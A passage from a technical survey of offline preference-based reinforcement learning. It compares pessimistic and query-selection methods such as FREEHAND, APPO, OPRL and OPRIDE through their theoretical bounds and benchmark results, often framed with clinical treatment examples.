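However, adaptation during use does not explain all of NEUBAY's results. On twelve simulated walking and running datasets, a version without memory, which cannot adapt in this way, averaged 75.8, compared with 80.1 for the full algorithm. On nine similar datasets, it scored slightly higher, 66.8 to 64.7. Memory was essential only in some maze tasks, where removing it cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. On many tasks, a learner can do well with neither a penalty nor adaptation.

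Ni and colleagues attribute this mainly to long simulated rollouts. A learner usually simulates a few steps and then adds an estimate of all later reward. Overestimation tends to come from that estimate. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. NEUBAY's rollouts often run for hundreds of steps. They stop when the models disagree more than they do anywhere on the recorded data, so the learner still uses uncertainty to limit how far it trusts the model, but not to lower the reward. Stopping much earlier reduced the average on the first twelve datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, with severe overestimation.

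Overall, NEUBAY came close to the best pessimistic methods but did not match them. The best of these averaged 83.6 on the twelve datasets and 73.3 on the nine. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. Its success depended on coverage.

| Type of records | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
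| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The pattern partly fits the analysis of Xiao and colleagues, in which pessimism helps less when the data contain little good behaviour. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY made almost no difference on the twelve datasets, and a large one reduced the average score to 57.4. On one hopping dataset, though, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty strength varied between datasets, and in the mazes every penalty hurt performance.

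Choosing that strength is a problem for the whole field. Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the real environment, and they note that the methods they compare it with were tuned the same way. A hospital could not do this, so the published scores for both kinds of method probably overstate how well the methods would perform using records alone.

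Averaging also depends on what the learner believes before it sees the data. If the learner in the original clinic starts by considering every success rate equally likely, then after two successes out of two it expects a rate of 0.75 and prefers that treatment to the good one, as the greedy learner did. If its initial belief is instead centred on 0.2 and carries the weight of ten observations, two successes raise its expectation only to 0.33, and it chooses correctly without a penalty. A learner with well-founded beliefs about untested actions may not need pessimism, but disagreement among neural networks is only a rough substitute for such beliefs. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

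## Pessimistic learning from a fixed set of preferences (FREEHAND)

A learner that cannot collect new transitions or preference labels has reason to be pessimistic about both the dynamics and the reward. FREEHAND, the algorithm Zhan and colleagues propose in their offline paper, is pessimistic about both. Its input is N pairs of recorded trajectories, with one preference label per pair.

FREEHAND does not choose queries. Pace and colleagues list it in a table of preference elicitation methods, but they note that Zhan and colleagues do not consider which queries to make, so the entry can only describe FREEHAND's learning rule. That rule still matters for elicitation, because a method that chooses queries must eventually turn the answers into a policy.

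### The max-min rule

FREEHAND has three steps.

1. It fits a reward function to the answers and a transition model to the recorded transitions, both by maximum likelihood.
2. It builds a confidence set around each of these two estimates.
3. It returns the policy π that maximizes

min over R′ and P′ of [ V(π; R′, P′) − E_ref[R′(τ)] ].

Here R′ and P′ range over the two confidence sets, and V(π; R′, P′) is the policy's expected return if both are correct. E_ref is the average over a *reference distribution* of trajectories.

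The reference is necessary because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. Suppose the answers show that plan A's return exceeds plan B's by 0.9 to 1.1. The returns could be 1.5 and 0.5, or 9.5 and 8.5. A's worst-case return then depends mostly on the lowest value the cap on returns allows, rather than on the answers. Its worst-case advantage over B is 0.9 whatever the constant is. Subtracting the reference's average return under the same R′ cancels the constant.

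Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that generated one side of the recorded pairs as the reference. If a policy generated those trajectories, that policy scores zero under every reward function when the dynamics are known, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. With high probability, the chosen policy's true advantage over the reference is at least its score, so FREEHAND does no worse than the doctors whose records it uses.

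### What the answers must cover

When the dynamics are known, the only error comes from the reward. For a candidate R′, let e(τ₀, τ₁) be its error about the difference in return between two trajectories:

e(τ₀, τ₁) = [R(τ₀) − R(τ₁)] − [R′(τ₀) − R′(τ₁)].

The *reward concentrability coefficient* is

C_R = max over R′ of E[e(τ₀, τ₁)] / √(E_data[e(τ₀, τ₁)²]),

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, τ₀ comes from the best policy and τ₁ from the reference. In the denominator, both come from the recorded pairs. A large C_R means that some reward function could agree with the true one on the recorded comparisons and still badly underrate the best policy. The suboptimality is, with high probability, at most

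C_R · κ · √(c · log(𝒩/δ) / N),

where c is a constant, δ is the acceptable probability of failure and 𝒩 is the *bracketing number*, a measure of the size of the reward class similar to the covering number.

C_R is never larger than √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the best policy and its probability in the records. Because this ratio is for whole trajectories, it can grow very quickly with their length. Suppose there is only one state, and at each of 20 steps doctors independently choose the better of two actions half the time. The ratio for single actions is 2, but C_tr is 2²⁰, or about a million, and its square root is 1,024. If the doctors choose the better action 90% of the time, C_tr is only about 8.2.

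Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single states and actions is not enough. The simplest version of their example has one state, and only the last two treatments of an episode matter. Either treatment A earns 1 each time and B earns nothing, or the reverse.

| Last two treatments | Share of the records | Return if A works | Return if B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
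| A, then B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, then B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each treatment appears in half the records at each step, so coverage is as even as it can be. But every recorded patient has a return of 1, so in both cases the answers are equally likely to go either way and don't help tell the cases apart. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to 2, so every learner loses at least 1 on average in one of them, however many answers it has. A learner that saw the reward at each step would know from a single record which treatment works. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help, because there is only one state. Comparing "A, then A" with "A, then B" would help, but the data doesn't include that comparison.

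The example works because the two choices always occur together in the records. If doctors choose independently and the reward is a sum over steps, different records separate the effects of different steps. In the 20-step example with even choices, C_R is then at most √10 (about 3.2) instead of 1,024. With κ = 9.5 and one unknown weight per step, a suboptimality of 0.1 still requires about 1.8 million answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, this advantage disappears, and Zhan and colleagues prove that the dependence on C_tr is essentially unavoidable.

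Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem differently in a version that uses comparisons of single actions, as one variant of REGIME does. The learner fits a model to these comparisons and picks the highest-rated action in each state. The records must cover the states that the best policy visits, but they need not contain its whole trajectories. The proof replaces pessimism with an assumption that near-ties between actions are rare. If the best action is always better by a clear margin, the number of answers needed grows only as 1/ε, instead of 1/ε².

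### What unknown dynamics add

When the dynamics are known, FREEHAND minimizes only over reward functions. Comparing this version with the one for unknown dynamics on the same problem isolates the effect of pessimism about the dynamics.

Suppose all that matters is whether a patient ends with normal blood pressure. The answers show that this is worth between 0.6 and 1.0 more than any other outcome, and half the recorded patients achieve it. Plan A uses a common drug, and plan B uses a rare one.

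| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the chance of normal pressure | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Worst-case advantage if that estimate is known to be exact | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Plausible range of the chance | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| Worst-case advantage over the whole range | 0.11 | −0.10 |

If the dynamics are known, both plans do better than the reference, and B is the better plan whatever normal pressure is worth. If the dynamics are unknown, B might do worse than the recorded treatment, so FREEHAND chooses A. The worst-case reward function also differs between the plans, with normal pressure worth its lowest value, 0.6, for A and its highest, 1.0, for B. The highest value is the worst case for B because a plan that achieves normal pressure less often loses more when normal pressure is worth more.

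This extra caution adds a second term to the bound, with the same form and coefficient C_T as the dynamics term in the previous section. C_T concerns single states and actions even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because the learner can estimate the dynamics one step at a time. The guarantee also becomes weaker. FREEHAND matches the doctors only up to the error in the dynamics, because the transition model may underestimate the return of their policy.

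### Where plain maximum likelihood fails

A learner could instead trust the best-fitting reward function. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show why this is risky even without any uncertainty about the dynamics. They assume that the reward is linear in known features. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, x the difference between a policy's expected features and a reference vector, and Σ a matrix that records which directions the comparisons cover. Their *pessimistic maximum likelihood* picks the policy with the highest

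xᵀθ̂ − f · √(xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x),

where f is the radius of the confidence set, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the estimated advantage over the reference. The second is a penalty based on the same kind of score that REGIME uses to choose queries. REGIME seeks comparisons with a high score because it can still ask about them, whereas this rule avoids policies with a high score because it cannot.

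The reference vector matters here for the same reason as in FREEHAND. If two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight. Without a reference, the penalty grows without limit as λ shrinks. If the reference is (1, 0), the unknown first weight cancels, and the square-root term in the penalty is at most 1.

Zhu and colleagues prove that in one four-action problem, the plain maximum-likelihood policy has an expected suboptimality of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above one. The pessimistic policy's suboptimality shrinks as 1/√n.

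A simpler case shows how more answers can fail to help. Suppose clinicians have compared treatments A and B a thousand times and found A better, but have compared C with A only once. If C's true return is 1 lower than A's, there is still a 27% chance that they preferred C. If they did, the fit raises C's reward as far as the cap allows, and the plain policy chooses C. The expected loss from this mistake is 0.27, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. The pessimistic rule chooses A because one comparison leaves C's reward very uncertain.

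Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated their four-action problem with 10 to 500 comparisons. Both rules used the same fitted weights. The weights' error on the recorded comparisons shrank, but only the pessimistic policy approached the best one. They built this problem to make maximum likelihood fail, so the result does not show how often it fails in practice.

Their guarantee for problems with several steps requires known dynamics. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues' bound for known dynamics matches this guarantee up to logarithmic factors, and it also applies to more general rewards.

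### Making the rule computable

Zhu and colleagues' penalty has a simple formula because their rewards are linear. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that FREEHAND's max-min step is computationally hard in general. For known dynamics, they suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty on reward functions that fit the answers poorly, then alternately adjusting the policy and the reward function. They expect this to work because a similar method did in ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

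Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, present a related algorithm, APPO, that comes with a guarantee. It treats the problem as a game between a policy and an adversary. After fitting a reward function to the answers, it repeats two steps:

1. The adversary chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the recorded behaviour. It pays a penalty for departing from the fitted reward function's estimates of the differences in return between recorded trajectories.
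2. The policy shifts towards actions with a higher expected return under the adversary's reward function.

The penalty in the first step replaces the confidence set, and computing it requires pairs of trajectories but no further answers. If the dynamics are unknown, the adversary instead chooses an estimate of the future return of each action in each state, which determines a reward function when combined with the fitted transition model. The algorithm can then compare the policy with the recorded behaviour at the recorded states, without simulated rollouts.

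According to Kang and Oh, APPO needs about as many answers as FREEHAND but many more unlabelled trajectories. The number of trajectories grows as 1/ε⁴ in APPO's bound and as 1/ε² in FREEHAND's, so halving the target suboptimality ε multiplies it by 16 for APPO and by four for FREEHAND. With 20 steps, R_max = 2, ε = 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 1, APPO's bound requires about 3 million times as many trajectories as FREEHAND's, ignoring constants and logarithms. APPO's proof also assumes a finite C_tr, so it still depends on trajectory coverage.

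Kang and Oh tested a practical version on eight simulated robot-arm tasks. A program used the true reward to compare recorded 25-step clips and labeled close pairs as ties. The main alternative, MR, passes a fitted reward model to implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates with 500 answers, averaged over five runs. The last column shows implicit Q-learning with the true reward.

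| Task | APPO | MR | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 53.5% | 10.1% | 88.3% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 64.3% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Turn a dial | 81.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| Close a box | 18.2% | 29.1% | 93.4% |
| Sweep | 26.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| Sweep into a hole | 24.1% | 28.4% | 78.8% |
| Open a drawer | 87.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Pull a lever | 75.8% | 79.3% | 98.5% |

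APPO does better than MR on three tasks and worse on five, though its average success rate is slightly higher (54% against 49%). With 1,000 answers, it does better on five of the eight, but its success rate on the sweeping task falls to 17%, against MR's 88%. Over both sets of results, APPO's average rank among five methods is 2.1 and MR's is 2.3. Kang and Oh call the performance "comparable", which is fair.

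These results do not isolate the value of pessimism about the reward. MR also has some protection against unfamiliar actions because it uses implicit Q-learning, which Zhu and colleagues list among the practical approximations of pessimism. On two tasks, APPO beats implicit Q-learning trained on the true reward, so some of its advantage must come from how it learns a policy, not from how it handles uncertain answers. The practical version of APPO used in the tests also replaces the transition model with the next recorded state, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it.

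## Queries taken from recorded trajectories (OPRL and OPRIDE)

FREEHAND and APPO learn from comparisons supplied with the dataset. A learner that can still query a person can choose which trajectories to compare, and the simplest source is the dataset itself. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) call this approach Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (OPRL) in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Showing a person two recorded trajectories does not require a simulator.

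### OPRL, step by step

1. The program cuts the recorded trajectories into short segments and forms a pool of random pairs.
2. A person compares a few of these pairs, and the program trains an ensemble of seven reward networks on the answers.
3. The program scores the remaining pairs, queries the person about the one with the highest score and retrains the networks. It repeats this until the budget of queries runs out.
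4. It labels every recorded transition with the reward that the networks predict.
5. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the labelled records.

The simplest variant skips the scoring and draws pairs uniformly at random. The main variant scores each pair by disagreement, p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that predict a preference for the first segment. With seven networks, a split of four to three scores 0.245 and a unanimous vote scores 0. This score does not depend on how confident each network is, so two almost identical segments can score highly if the predictions fall on either side of 50%, although the answer would give the learner almost no information.

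Shin and colleagues also tried information gain, the measure that MoP-RL uses. In addition, they tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and needs less computation. Choosing pairs by disagreement under dropout did worse than random choice on four of their five main tasks.

Step 4 treats the predicted rewards as if they were correct. OPRL's only pessimism is whatever the offline algorithm in step 5 contains.

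### Learning a task that nobody recorded

The recordings do not have to show the task the person has in mind. In one test, the dataset contained recordings of a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open maze. One of the researchers preferred segments in which it moved anticlockwise around the maze. No recording contained a full lap, but the learned policy circled indefinitely because the offline algorithm could join pieces of different recordings.

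The cart-pole results are easier to measure. The dataset held 1,000 recordings of random actions, each 200 steps long. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps per recording, and OPRL's policy kept it there for 111. When the preferred behaviour was spinning the pole anticlockwise, the count rose from 72 steps in the recordings to 190 under OPRL's policy. A policy can therefore perform a new behaviour if the recordings contain the parts of that behaviour.

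### Which benchmarks need a reward at all

Before testing their selection rules, Shin and colleagues checked whether performance on the usual test tasks depends on the reward. They took 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of the returns for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those followed by high returns.

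| Dataset | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |

In the mazes, a learner trained with an uninformative reward does about as badly as a random policy. But on the hopper, a constant reward works slightly better than the true one. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reported the same pattern.

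AWR's formula explains the result. The algorithm gives each recorded action the weight

exp((R − V)/β),

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the average return from that state and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, R and V are zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm simply copies the records. Copying a good policy gives good results. A constant positive reward can do even better, because longer recordings then have higher returns. A hopper's recording ends when it falls, so recordings with long survival get more weight.

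Shin and colleagues kept only the datasets on which the best uninformative reward scored below the true reward by at least 20% of the gap between the true reward and the worst uninformative reward. Five of the 17 qualified: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, the half-cheetah with random data and one kitchen task. The evidence for including the kitchen task is weak, since the true reward and the zero reward both score 0.3 after rounding.

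The choice also depends on the algorithm. With AWR, removing the reward barely changes the return on the half-cheetah dataset that mixes data from different stages of training (4,138 against 3,935). With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, the return falls from 5,603 to 1,145.

### Why a wrong reward can be enough

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained policies on misleading rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Across five offline algorithms and about 16,000 training runs, many of these policies still performed well. On some hopper and two-legged walker datasets, they outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

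Part of the explanation is that pessimism makes a learner avoid actions whose consequences the records do not show. The other part is that records often contain mainly good behaviour, or stop when things go wrong.

Suppose the reversed reward gives a hopping robot −0.5 at every step for moving forwards, and the lowest possible reward is −1. With a discount of 0.99 per step, hopping forever is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.99) = −50. An ordinary learner might learn to fall over, because that ends the episode. But Li and colleagues remove the transitions that end in a fall, so the data do not show what happens after one. A sufficiently pessimistic learner assigns falling the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, and therefore keeps hopping.

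They prove that such a learner approximately maximizes return under the reward it was given, subject to almost never leaving the recorded states and actions. The wrong reward then affects only the choice among policies that stay within the data, so if all of those policies are good, the learned policy is good too. Copying recorded actions one at a time does not give the same protection, because a recorded action may still lead to a state from which the data contains no further steps.

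The effect disappears when the recorded data contain many different ways to survive. On hopper and walker datasets that mix several behaviour policies, learners generally needed the true reward to do well. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length does not separate good behaviour from bad. With wrong rewards, learners on half-cheetah mostly did no better than imitating the recorded behaviour, although imitation was enough when the data came from an expert.

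A learner trained on records from a hospital with competent doctors may need few answers to its preference queries, because staying close to the records already gives reasonable treatment. But a high score on such data does not show that the answers helped or that the learner chose its queries well. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, which also works for preference-based methods.

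### Does disagreement beat random choice?

Shin and colleagues compared the selection rules on their five chosen tasks, training policies with AWR and generating answers from the true reward. They used roughly 10 to 15 answers in the mazes and about 200 on the half-cheetah. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return from training with the true reward.

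| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Half-cheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 |

The paper concludes that disagreement outperforms random choice on all five tasks, but its own results show this on only four. The exception is the traffic task. After ten rounds of queries on that task, the reward networks trained on disagreement queries predicted 88% of unseen comparisons correctly, compared with 84% for those trained on random queries, but they led to a worse policy. IDRL similarly showed that learning the reward more accurately does not necessarily produce a better policy.

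The advantage also depends on the offline algorithm. With CQL, choosing pairs by disagreement scored lower than choosing them at random in both the small maze (54.8 against 87.0) and the medium maze (33.1 against 41.1).

Six people took part in a study in the medium maze. The networks could not retrain quickly enough between answers, so each person first compared 100 random pairs and the selection rule then picked 15 of them. The average return was 119.8 with random selection, 117.3 with disagreement and 134.6 with the true reward. Shin and colleagues attribute disagreement's lack of advantage to the small pool, which left the rule little to choose from. Combining all 600 answers raised the scores for both random selection and disagreement to about 122.5. People can evidently teach the task with a few answers on recorded segments, but the study provides no evidence that disagreement is a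 good way to choose them.

### OPRIDE: querying about differences in value

*OPRIDE*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, also takes its pairs from the dataset, but it looks for disagreement about value instead of reward. The value of a state is the return the learner expects from that state on if it acts well.

After each answer, OPRIDE retrains two reward networks on different resamples of the answers. It then trains a value function for each one on the recorded transitions, using implicit Q-learning. With V₁ and V₂ as the two value functions, it queries the pair of recorded segments with the largest

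|(V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)) − (V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂))|.

Consider three segments with these values:

| Segment | V₁ | V₂ | V₁ − V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The two value functions assign very different values to A, and also to C. But both assign C a higher value than A, V₁ by 1 and V₂ by 2, so the score for that pair is only 1. The score for A and B is 9, because V₁ puts A higher by 6 and V₂ puts B higher by 3. The person's answer about A and B would help to decide between the two value functions.

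Yang and colleagues prefer to choose queries by disagreement about value, for the same reason that motivates IDRL. Choosing them by disagreement about rewards can waste queries on actions that no good policy would take. A state's value assumes good actions afterwards, so uncertainty about the rewards of bad actions doesn't affect it.

This brings OPRIDE close to policy-based selection, but the practical algorithm doesn't check whether a plausibly optimal policy would visit the segments it selects. For example, the two functions may disagree about the value of a dead end in a maze even if no good route goes there.

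The queries must be asked one at a time, and the training before each query increases from 10,000 steps for the first to 100,000 for the tenth. A run with ten queries takes about an hour on a single GPU. This is manageable for a robotics lab, but a clinician would spend most of the hour waiting.

### Pessimism without a transition model

OPRL and OPRIDE do not build a transition model, so they cannot search for the worst plausible one. Part of their pessimism about the dynamics comes from the offline algorithm. AWR and implicit Q-learning learn only from recorded actions, so they never need to estimate the value of untried ones. CQL estimates those values but lowers them. Li and colleagues found that implicit Q-learning was sometimes pessimistic enough to succeed with wrong rewards, even though it has no explicit penalty.

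OPRIDE adds a second safeguard when it learns the final policy. The learning target for an action is

r̂(s, a) + γ̂(s, a) · V(s′),

where r̂ is the average predicted reward, s′ is the next recorded state and γ̂ is the discount. Usually γ̂ is 0.99. For the 30% of transitions in each training batch on which the value estimates disagree most, it is 0.7. If the predicted reward is 0.5 and the next state's value is 40, the target falls from 40.1 to 28.5.

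A smaller discount factor amounts to pessimism about the dynamics. Multiplying the next state's value by 0.7 is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.99 and assuming a 29% chance of falling into a dead end worth nothing, since 0.99 × 0.71 ≈ 0.7. If rewards cannot be negative, a dead end is the worst possible outcome. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves more generally that the best value under a lower discount factor equals a worst-case value over a set of transition models.

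In OPRIDE, the discount mainly guards against errors in the reward, because the value functions use different reward networks. They all learn from the same recorded trajectories, so they can share mistakes about the dynamics.

The rule has two further weaknesses. It always penalizes 30% of the transitions, however much the value functions disagree. It also lowers estimates only if future values are positive. If they are negative, a smaller discount factor raises the estimates instead. Preference comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so the designer must set it, as the paper does in its theory by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

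Performance also depends on the settings. On a task of closing a tap, the score was 58.2 with the smaller discount at 0.6, 73.1 at 0.7 and 61.4 at 0.8, although Yang and colleagues describe performance as robust to this discount. The published values of 0.7 and 30% gave the best average score on all four tasks they tested. As with NEUBAY, a hospital could not tune the settings this way.

### Results with ten queries

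The main experiments use Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through mazes. Each method gets ten queries about 50-step segments and then learns a policy with implicit Q-learning. The table shows normalized returns averaged over five runs. The Preference Transformer fits the reward with a different kind of neural network and uses random queries here.

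| Method | Meta-World, 10 tasks | AntMaze, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.4 | 50.4 |
| IDRL | 57.0 | 52.8 |
| OPRIDE | 65.3 | 56.8 |

The ten Meta-World scores reported for OPRIDE average 67.3, so the published average seems to contain a small error. An appendix covers 24 tasks, on which OPRIDE averages 61.3, IDRL 52.5 and OPRL 32.9. OPRIDE scores highest on 18 of them. On AntMaze, it scores highest on three of the six datasets and has a modest overall lead.

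The comparisons with the older methods are hard to interpret. Seven of OPRL's ten queries were random, to start its seven networks, and only three were chosen by disagreement. OPRL also scored zero on both medium-sized AntMaze datasets, where the Preference Transformer scored 63.5 with random queries, so poor query selection cannot fully explain OPRL's result. IDRL normally needs the environment to evaluate its candidate policies. The paper states that it uses IDRL's published code but does not explain what replaces the environment.

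An ablation gives cleaner evidence because it varies only the choice of queries. All three columns below use OPRIDE's discount rule.

| Task | Random | Reward disagreement | Value differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Press a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Close a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Close a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Insert a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
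| Reach | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweep | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing queries by disagreement about the reward does better than random choice on three tasks and worse on four. Together with the mixed results for OPRL, this is fair evidence that the method is unreliable when the query budget is small. Choosing by value differences does best on every task, but almost two-thirds of its gain over random choice comes from two tasks, peg insertion and sweeping.

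The discount rule also helps. With random queries, the Preference Transformer averages 45.8 on these seven tasks without it and 58.1 with it. A rule that penalizes the predicted reward instead averages 46.6. The discount's advantage over a reward penalty looks much larger in another of the paper's comparisons, but that one takes its penalty scores from the runs with random queries, so it changes both the queries and the form of pessimism.

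A program answered the queries in these experiments. In a separate test on five Atari games, 15 people each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest on all five games. On Breakout, it scored 257, compared with 154 for IDRL and 126 for OPRL.

### The controls with wrong rewards

On seven Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues also ran the controls that Li and colleagues recommend. The table adds their scores for OPRL on the same tasks.

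| Task | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | OPRL, 10 queries | OPRIDE, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a coffee mug | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push behind a wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 45.4 |
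| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

OPRIDE does better than every control, so the answers to its queries carry useful information. The difference is large on the coffee and sweeping tasks, but on "push" it is only 1.6 points, less than the standard deviation of OPRIDE's score. A separate table of results by number of queries lists OPRIDE's score on "push" with ten queries as 50.9 rather than 59.1, which would put it below the zero-reward control. With 20 queries its score rises to 76.8, so the answers help once there are enough of them.

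A zero reward also beats OPRL on six of the seven tasks, so the reward OPRL fitted to so few comparisons must have been worse than none in this set-up. Some of OPRIDE's lead over OPRL probably comes from its protection against a bad reward, not from better queries.

The zero-reward figures are puzzling. Implicit Q-learning weights recorded actions much as AWR does, so with zero rewards it should roughly copy the data. But copying scores only 1.2 on "push" in the table by number of queries, while implicit Q-learning with zero rewards scores 57.5. The runs may differ in a way that the paper does not describe.

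OPRIDE's data are harder than the Meta-World datasets of Li and colleagues, which came entirely from a scripted policy that solves the task, mostly with some added noise. Only 5% of OPRIDE's recordings come from such a noisy script, and the rest come from a version that replaces 80% of its actions with random ones. By the same reasoning, gains should be smaller on cleaner data, and OPRIDE's other robot experiments mostly show this. On the half-cheetah with medium-quality data, for example, OPRL scores 41.9, the Preference Transformer 42.1 and OPRIDE 42.4.

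### A guarantee for a different algorithm

The paper's main theorem bounds the suboptimality by two terms. Ignoring constants, they are

√(C† · log(N|Q||Π|) / (N(1 − γ)²)) + √(κ · d · log(K|ΔR|) / (K(1 − γ))).

The left-hand term depends on N, the size of the dataset, and on C†, which measures how much larger a value function's errors can be along the best policy's path than on the recorded data. The right-hand term depends on K, the number of queries, and on d, the Eluder dimension of the possible differences in return. |Q|, |Π| and |ΔR| are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and return differences.

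More queries therefore cannot make up for poor coverage, and more records cannot make up for too few answers. With ten queries, however, the bound is too loose to be informative. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted returns of two 50-step segments can differ by almost 40, which makes κ about 10¹⁷.

The dependence on √κ also looks too favourable. Converting an error in probability into an error in return can multiply the squared error by κ², but the proof uses a factor of only κ. Correcting this would make the term grow in proportion to κ, as in the earlier bounds.

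A larger difficulty is that the theorem applies to a different algorithm from the practical one. The theoretical version uses the recorded data to compute a pessimistic policy for each plausible reward function. It then selects the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, samples a trajectory from each, and shows both to the person. Because it has no transition model, it has to run the policies in the real environment to sample these trajectories, which an offline learner is not allowed to do. The practical version picks recorded segments instead and never builds the set of candidate policies.

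Another theorem in the appendix allows for queries restricted to the dataset by adding a third term,

√(C · log(N|ΔR|) / (N(1 − γ))),

where C is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state occurs in the records. The paper omits the proof of this term as standard.

The two-treatment example from Zhan and colleagues gives reason to doubt the bound. The records contain "A, then B" and "B, then A", both with the same return, and the best policy repeats whichever treatment works. Scaling the second reward to offset the discount keeps the returns equal. Every policy visits the same states, so C is 1 and the bound shrinks to zero as the records and queries increase. But comparing complete recorded trajectories can never show which treatment works, because their returns are equal.

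Cutting trajectories into segments, as OPRL and OPRIDE do in practice, can solve this problem. If a person can compare the last treatment alone, A against B, the answer shows which one works. But the benefit must be visible within the segment. In the sepsis simulator, the reward comes only when the patient survives or dies, so any two segments from the middle of a stay have the same return.

### What no selection rule can ask

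A dataset of 10,000 sepsis episodes contains about 50 million pairs, but each pair compares two treatments that doctors gave. If no doctor gave a certain combination of drugs to patients with low oxygen, the learner cannot include it in a query. The reward networks will still predict a reward for it by extrapolating from other treatments. Pace and colleagues later proved a bound for OPRL that includes a coefficient for how well the records cover the reward, and this coefficient remains no matter how the learner selects its pairs.

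Limiting queries to recorded trajectories often does little harm. The records would not show what an unrecorded treatment does, so a pessimistic learner would avoid it even if a clinician approved of it.

The restriction matters more when the records contain each part of a good plan but not the whole. Suppose some doctors gave antibiotics early and others gave vasopressors late, but none did both. The records may still contain enough data on how patients respond at each step for the learner to predict the combined course. It may then adopt that plan, as OPRL's robot learned to circle a maze from recordings that contained no complete lap. But neither OPRL nor OPRIDE can first get a clinician's preference between the combined course and the usual one, because no chart of the combined course exists. The learner would have to generate one from a transition model.

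## Queries on trajectories simulated from offline data (Sim-OPRL)

Pace and colleagues presented Simulated Offline Preference-based Reward Learning (Sim-OPRL) in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The method simulates trajectories, and a person compares these instead of recorded ones.

### One round, step by step

Sim-OPRL first trains five transition models, each on a different resample of the records. Their average is the model P̂. The uncertainty u_T is the same measure of their disagreement as in the earlier section on pessimism. No new transitions will arrive, so the learner does this only once. It then repeats the following steps until it has used up its queries:

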